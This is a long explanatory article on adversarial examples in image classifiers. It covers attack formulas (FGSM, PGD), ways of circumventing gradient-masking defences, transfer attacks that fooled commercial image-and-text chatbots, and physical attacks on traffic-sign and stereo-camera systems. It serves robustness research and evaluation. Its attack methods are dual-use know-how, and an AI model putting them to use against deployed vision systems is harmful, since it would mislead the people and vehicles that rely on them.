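# Adversarial examples and learned features: why classifiers fail on slightly altered inputs, and whether better representations prevent it

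## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong even though the right answer has not changed. The input is usually a photograph, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labels the original correctly labels the copy as something unrelated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants among the other systems an attacker might want to fool, but researchers mostly measure robustness on images.

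The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They made almost invisible changes to photographs and showed them to AlexNet, then a leading image classifier. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published figure an ostrich. They found a tiny change that caused an error for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They had expected a network that does well on new photographs to be stable under such changes, which are too small to turn one object into another. Researchers had already been studying attacks on learning systems for years, and Carlini and colleagues cite work going back to 2004.

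### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the field's main benchmark, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

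A neural network turns this point into an answer in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule to them (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results on. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is the input's representation at that layer. A feature is a quantity computed from the input that the classifier uses as evidence for a class, such as the strength of a curved stroke in a digit classifier.

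Features seem to correspond to directions in the whole representation, which need not line up with the individual numbers in it. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that gave the highest value for a single unit of a layer and found that they had something visible in common, such as a rounded lower stroke. The images that gave the highest values for random weighted combinations of units looked just as coherent. This evidence is weak because they judged the images by eye.

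The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so moving an image across it changes the answer.

Training a network requires a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. This is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss falls. Most attacks also use backpropagation, but they hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust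 the pixels slightly so that the loss rises.

### The definition, and what 8/255 permits

Take an image x with true class y, and write f(x)ᵢ for the classifier's score for class i. A perturbation δ, one number for each number in the image, makes x + δ an adversarial example if

argmaxᵢ f(x + δ)ᵢ ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  and the true class of x + δ is still y.

The altered values must also remain valid pixel values. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖·‖ is a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Nobody checks image by image that the true class is unchanged. Instead, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, researchers choose the budget so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker whose budget allows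 changing every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ budget limits each number separately and allows all of them to change at once. The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Suppose one pixel has red, green and blue values of 120, 200 and 60. The attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 52 to 68, and can change the values of each of the other 1,023 pixels by the same amounts.

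The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget therefore limits the combined size of all the changes. With the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels out of 255. Changing all of them by eight levels, which the ℓ∞ budget permits, would produce an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

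Neither norm is a good model of what real attackers do or of what people notice. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms because they make claims of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a classifier that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Robustness within these limits does not, however, imply robustness under more realistic ones.

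### How an attack finds one

Random changes are a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Carefully chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, which worked but was slow.

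Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut that needs only one gradient. Over a small enough region the loss L behaves roughly like a straight slope, so that L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL. Under an ℓ∞ budget each number may move by at most ε, and each contributes to the sum independently of the rest. The best choice is therefore to move every number by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

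x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. In its best-known demonstration, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a network classified an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

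The slope is only approximately straight, though, and over the full distance ε the approximation can be bad. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking several short steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The attack begins at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, moves every number by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any number outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, if the original red value is 120, the budget is eight levels, and a step would take the value to 129, the projection returns it to 128. The attack then repeats these steps from the new point. For an ℓ2 budget, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long. Both formulas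 push the input away from the true class, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class the attacker chooses.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became the standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way, but PGD as people actually ran it was a weaker attack than the conjecture suggested.

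All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the scores or the final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with white-box access, even though it can seem unrealistically generous, because of a principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

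A black-box attacker, who lacks the target's gradients, can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the results on the target. This often works because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. In early experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, altered digits made for one small network also fooled a second network with smaller layers 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise fooled it 0% of the time. Transfer is usually weaker than a direct attack. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD on its own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained in the ordinary way.

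### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the 8/255 budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) finds that papers on defences still report these two numbers but seldom add the clean accuracy of a comparable network without the defence, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduced clean accuracy.

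Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Researchers rely on the strongest attack tried because they can't check every perturbation. A budget of eight levels either way allows up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, and the count of combinations has 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of work as the problem grows. An attack that succeeds on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but if the attack fails, the image counts as a success for the classifier even though an adversarial example may still exist. Measured robust accuracy can therefore only be equal to the true value or too high. A mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists gives a bound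 from the other side, usually a much looser one.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack, even when the network itself stays the same. The network just mentioned had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean inputs, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

A weak attack can inflate robustness scores, but gradient masking is a worse problem. A defence masks gradients when it hides how to change an input to cause an error, without removing the adversarial examples.

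Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 can make it look robust without removing any adversarial examples. The highest logit stays the highest, so the network classifies every input as before. But the softmax now gives the leading class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network in which almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way. An attack on its cross-entropy left it with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. A set of attacks that did not all depend on that loss reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made PGD much more effective.

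Masking can also come from the design of a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes, which are operations with no usable derivative, random changes to the input that make each gradient unreliable, and very long chains of computation in which gradients become too small or too large to use. An attacker can get around each of them. If a defence cleans up the image with a non-differentiable step that leaves it nearly the same, the attacker can run the step as designed but compute the gradient as if it did nothing. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on masking, and these methods broke six of them completely and the seventh in part.

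If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or a one-step attack beats PGD, masking has probably made the gradients misleading. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of these signs does not show that the gradients are sound.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make basic robustness tests more reliable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the results don't depend on how well someone tunes them. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and resume from the best point so far. One of these raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer,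 and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety is needed because one network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone, when its true accuracy under attack was 0.00%.

On 48 of 49 defended networks from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

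AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure, so a new defence can defeat it, by accident or otherwise, without being robust. Researchers therefore also call for adaptive attacks, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Even adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had evaluated with adaptive attacks, and circumvented all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

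Croce and colleagues are more optimistic about a restricted class of networks. Their leaderboard, RobustBench, excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside them, and they argue that AutoAttack is accurate enough for most of the rest. The leaderboard's entries mostly support this, with some exceptions. One network's accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once someone added examples transferred from a related network, and another's fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench publishes the lower figure beside the AutoAttack score, under the heading "best known robust accuracy".

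## How widespread are these errors?

Researchers have found adversarial examples in almost every kind of image classifier they have attacked. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found them in networks ranging from small ones that classify handwritten digits to AlexNet and a network of about a billion weights that had learned its features from ten million unlabelled YouTube images. On AlexNet, the average change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels out of 255. Szegedy's group chose its published examples at random, including the altered images that AlexNet labelled as ostriches.

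### Ordinary networks at the standard budget

The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, which loses all its accuracy under attack, is one architecture tested on one set of images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, used PGD to attack a wider range of networks at the same 8/255 budget. One is a multilayer perceptron, which treats the pixels as a plain list of numbers. The others are convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of the picture.

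| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after helpful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | CIFAR-10 | 58.09% | 0.91% | 99.31% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.90% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.57% | 0.32% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76.64% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
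| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.03% | 0.02% | 100.00% |

PGD is not the strongest attack available, but scores this close to zero leave almost nothing for a stronger one to find.

The last column comes from the opposite experiment, in which Tao's group made changes of the same size that lowered the loss for the correct class. The networks then classified nearly every image correctly, including the ones they had got wrong before. This worked even for a ResNet-18 trained on labels that were 90% noise, which scored 9.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about the same as guessing, and 100% on images altered this way.

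Even images that a network classifies easily are vulnerable. Almost any image has both correctly and incorrectly classified inputs within 8/255 of it, and we can tell very little about how close those inputs are to each other from the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

### Large random noise and small chosen changes

Random changes hardly affect the same kinds of network. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of random and adversarial changes. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, trained a small convolutional network on each, and searched for an adversarial example near every image. In the median problem, they found one for about 90% of the test images.

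For each of those images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long (in ℓ2 distance) as the one the attack had found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for only 2.57% of the images. When the perturbations were up to ten times as long, this rose to 40.57%. The contrast between the attack and random perturbations was sharper on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for a standard ResNet50, but random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the answer for only 2.5% of those images.

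Part of the reason is that a perturbation helps the attacker only as far as it points towards the decision boundary, and random noise mostly points in other directions. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any direction chosen in advance, and the fraction falls to about 1/388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Sutton and colleagues prove that for an image near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

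On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random tries at ten times the length of the attack's perturbation succeeded for two images in five. They would almost never succeed if the boundaries were flat and the attack had found the nearest crossing. Either the boundaries bend or the attack missed closer crossings.

A developer who tests a classifier by adding random noise to images can see almost no errors, even when an attacker could make the same network fail on nine images out of ten. In Sutton's CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images left the networks nearly as easy to attack and considerably less accurate on unaltered images.

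### Unrecognisable images that networks label with confidence

Networks also make confident errors on inputs that are far from any real photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm alters an image at random, shows it to the network, and keeps it if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image did. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a top-scoring image for each class.

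For a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations of evolution produced images that looked like television static but that the network labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, although static-like images for 45 classes reached 99% or more.

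Nguyen's group had more success when a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. People could not name the objects in these images, but the images did have some of the objects' features. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange against the blue of water. Many images repeated one motif, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network relied more on local details than on an object's overall structure, which seems fair, though it rests on a selection of images.

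These images have no original and no true class to preserve, so they are not adversarial examples as defined earlier. Expecting a sensible label is also slightly unfair, because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, which left the network no way to output "none of these". It could still have spread its probability evenly over the classes, but it didn't. The set of inputs that AlexNet classifies as starfish must extend well beyond pictures of starfish.

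Nguyen's group tried to fix the digit network by retraining it with an extra class for fooling images, then ran the evolution again. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. A second network, which had not been used to produce the evolved images, also classified some of them with 99.99% confidence.

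### Transfer from one model to another

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer only because the networks trained on the same images. They split the digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused errors only 2.7% of the time. The same direction of change could therefore fool both networks, though the second often needed a larger change.

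Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the test to models other than neural networks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both classify an image using a weighted sum of its raw pixels, and the SVM also places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the input. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an image the label of the most similar training images.

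On handwritten digits, examples made for logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. A vote among all five models failed on up to 44.14% of the examples. The attacks on logistic regression could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, so these rates are weak evidence about changes too small to see.

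When perturbations are large, random noise might cause the same errors. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) compares adversarial examples with random perturbations. Examples made for neural networks fooled SVMs much more often than random perturbations did, but examples made for SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more often.

Transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to fool a ResNet-50, then tested them on a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. At a budget of 16/255, an attack from 2018 fooled the transformer 11.8% of the time, while the group's own attack fooled it 60.2% of the time. A low transfer rate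 is therefore weak evidence that two models make different errors, because a better attack may not exist yet. Forcing a particular wrong answer is much harder, and even the best attack made the transformer give the chosen label only 3.4% of the time. Researchers disagree about why separate models share errors. The main proposed explanations are fragile patterns in the data and crowding among a network's features.

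### Classifiers with hand-designed features

One might suspect that these errors come from the features networks learn. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested classifiers that use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) instead. HOG is a fixed procedure that engineers designed for computer vision before deep learning became dominant, so only the classifier that takes its output as input learns from examples. HOG turns the picture grey, divides it into small square cells, and records how much edge there is in each of several orientations within each cell. In the basic version of the experiment, a 64 × 64 picture had 64 cells and six orientations, which gave 384 numbers.

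Hsain's group altered CIFAR-10 pictures to make adversarial examples for VGG16, a convolutional network. They then computed HOG features from the altered pictures and passed them to four standard classifiers, which they had not used to make the examples. The table gives accuracy after the one-step fast gradient sign attack.

| Classifier on HOG features | Clean, images held out of training | Clean, training images | Training images altered at 4/255 | Training images altered at 8/255 |
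|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel SVM (curved boundary) | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |

The experiment's flaw is that it attacked the same images the classifiers had trained on. The kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered images outside the training set was only 33.4%. Most of the fall could therefore have happened only because the altered images no longer matched the ones it had memorised. The linear SVM gives clearer evidence because it had memorised almost nothing, and it still lost about a third of its accuracy at 4/255. At 8/255 all four classifiers fell well below their held-out accuracy, so memorisation can't explain those results.

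Hsain and colleagues did not compare the attacks with random noise, however, and this matters more than usual here. The one-step attack did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and HOG setting, even though PGD is the stronger attack on VGG16 itself. The researchers suggest that PGD exploits details peculiar to VGG16 that HOG discards. Any disturbance that scrambles edges may also cause some of the damage, whatever its direction, and a comparison with random noise would have helped test this. Their claim that vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems" is broader than their data support, because they used one source network and one dataset and did not repeat any runs.

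Other evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that learned hidden features are not necessary for the problem. Szegedy and colleagues directly attacked several digit classifiers, including some with no hidden layers. An average change of 0.062 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero for the most accurate of these, which was trained with a light penalty on large weights. Two networks, each with two hidden layers, needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065. The simpler classifier made far more mistakes on clean digits (7.4% against about 1.6%), but it was about as easy to attack.

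It is therefore hard to argue that learned hidden features alone cause these errors. Every classifier in these experiments still learned from examples how much weight to give different evidence, and learned features could make the problem better or worse.

### Models that combine images and text

Current chatbots that accept pictures still make these errors, although they are far larger than the networks above, have trained on much more varied data, and answer in sentences. Niu and colleagues tested five commercial models on photographs they had altered without using any of those models. Average classification accuracy fell from 79.18% to 47.54% with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

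Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, attempted the harder task of making a model describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They again worked without access to the target models, and another language model judged whether the description matched the chosen scene. Across ten commercial models, they succeeded 77.1% of the time at 16/255. On six of those models, halving the permitted change to 8/255 reduced the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. When they asked six commercial models ordinary questions about altered pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

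Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. For one model, the attack success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with a lot of it. This makes some sense if the error occurs when the model first encodes the picture, because the reasoning then starts from a wrong description. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered image of a panda that three commercial chatbots all described as a dog, similar to the 2014 example in which an altered panda was classified as a gibbon.

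It is difficult to tell whether newer models are becoming more robust. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists success rates from 2023 of between 22% and 86% on four commercial systems, but those attacks had different goals and methods. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing the same attacks on different models, using altered pairs of pictures and captions. One existing attack succeeded 69.01% of the time on the smallest GPT-4.1 model and 32.92% on the smallest GPT-5 model. But attacks have also improved. On the ten models that Nie's group tested, an attack published in 2025 succeeded 36.2% of the time, less than half the rate of the new attack.

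### Physical objects and sensors

All of these attackers could set every pixel exactly. Someone who alters a real object must also deal with changes in distance, angle and lighting, and with the camera's effects on the image, but such attacks can still work. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), researchers projected patterned light onto everyday objects and filmed them with a phone on a tripod. Models that combine images and text mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control.

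Attacks on complete products have succeeded much less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models on sale in the United States against published attacks that hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from a camera. They first confirmed that their versions of the attacks worked on the research models for which they had been designed, with success rates between 60.5% and 98.7%. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle had no effect, while the other two worked reliably. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

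Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that the cars' systems store each detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent moments, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Storing detections has the opposite effect when an attacker tries to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. Error rates on individual images can therefore be much higher or lower than the error rate of the whole system.

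Related failures occur outside classification. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work on systems that use two cameras to calculate distance. These failures are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the systems produce distances instead of class labels and the misleading patterns are plainly visible. The systems match points in one camera's view with the same points in the other's, and stripes or checks contain many similar points that can be mismatched. When the researchers projected a checkered pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. They found the weakness in conventional hand-written algorithms as well as in AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points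 out that a striped fence can cause the same mistake without an attacker.

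## Does high-dimensional space make them unavoidable?

An attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at once. Some researchers think this freedom is enough to produce adversarial examples, whatever features a classifier has learned. Others have proved that, under certain assumptions, no classifier can avoid them. Researchers disagree mostly about whether photographs satisfy those assumptions.

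### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest version of the argument. A linear classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. The gradient of the score is just w, so the fast gradient sign method gives the largest possible change:

w·δ = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of w. If the image has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no number moves by more than ε. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, typically adding up to only about εm√n if the weights are similar in size.

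Goodfellow's group tested this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered by an attack with ε = 0.25.

A large n isn't enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable, though. The attack works only if ε‖w‖₁ is larger than the original score, and the score can also grow with n. Suppose two classes differed by 0.2 in every pixel value. Each value would then be 0.1 from the midpoint between the classes, so changing each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.03) could not reach the midpoint, however many pixels there were. Linear classifiers are vulnerable when the evidence in each pixel is weak compared with ε.

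Many parts of a neural network are nearly linear because designers choose parts that are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes networks linear enough for the same attack to work. The evidence is mixed. A network that replaces negative values with zero divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their one-step adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The paper treats this as refuting the linearity argument, which seems too strong, since a path can cross many regions while the slope stays roughly the same. But PGD beats the one-step attack, so the slope must change enough to affect the result.

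The argument from high dimensionality is well supported for untrained networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights.

None of this makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that stays constant around every training image, which a linear classifier can't do. This doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function.

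### How a rare error can be close to everything

The impossibility theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't too small lies close to nearly every point.

A sphere of radius 1 is the easiest case. In n dimensions, a random point on the surface has a coordinate along any given axis through the centre that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. On an ordinary globe, where n is 3, the standard deviation is 0.58, and points turn up at every latitude. In 500 dimensions it is 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever axis is chosen.

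Suppose a classifier makes errors only in a cap around one pole, and the cap covers 1% of the surface. On a globe, the nearest error to a point on the equator is about 1.27 away in a straight line. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height along the axis is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√500. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the edge of the cap is at a height of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. A typical point is near height zero, so it is only about 0.10 from an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

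Rearranging the errors can't move them farther from the average point. In a plane, a border of fixed width adds less area to a circle than to any other shape of the same area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains how this fact, the isoperimetric inequality, generalises to other spaces. On a sphere, a border adds the least area to a cap, so any other error region covering 1% of the surface would be at least as close to the average point as a cap of that size.

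Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Their task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere. For any classifier that gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

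This distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 at one in ten million.

Gilmer's group trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, keeping every step on the sphere so that the true class could not change, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the distances to the nearest error were close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate.

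The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One of Gilmer's designs, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but 325 of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were wrong, and it had adversarial examples.

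A classifier with better features can also solve the task with a modest amount of data, according to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018). Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore joins the inner points into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A small perturbation hardly affects this pattern.

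### Theorems that apply to more than spheres

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to describe something closer to photographs. They assume that a smooth function generates every image from d independent random numbers, each with a normal distribution. Let L be the most the image can change per unit of movement in those numbers. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

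1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If L = 1 and a typical image has a norm of √d, a change of size η is about a fifth of the image's norm when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. Under these assumptions, two classifiers that agree on nearly every image must also share adversarial perturbations, which would explain some of the transfer between classifiers.

The theorem covers any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the true class changes too. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, which changes its answer only when the true class changes. Under Fawzi's assumptions with a large d, people's own answers would also have to change after very small alterations. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that if human vision is robust, smooth functions of very many random numbers can't be a good model of natural images.

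They also estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, using an image generator with d = 100. For at least a quarter of images, some change of no more than a tenth of the image's norm should alter any classifier's answer. Changes of only about 0.0002 of the norm, roughly 500 times smaller, altered the answers of the ordinarily trained networks they attacked, and an adversarially trained network required 0.002. The true limit may be lower than their estimate, but with this estimate the theorem explains very little of the weakness they measured.

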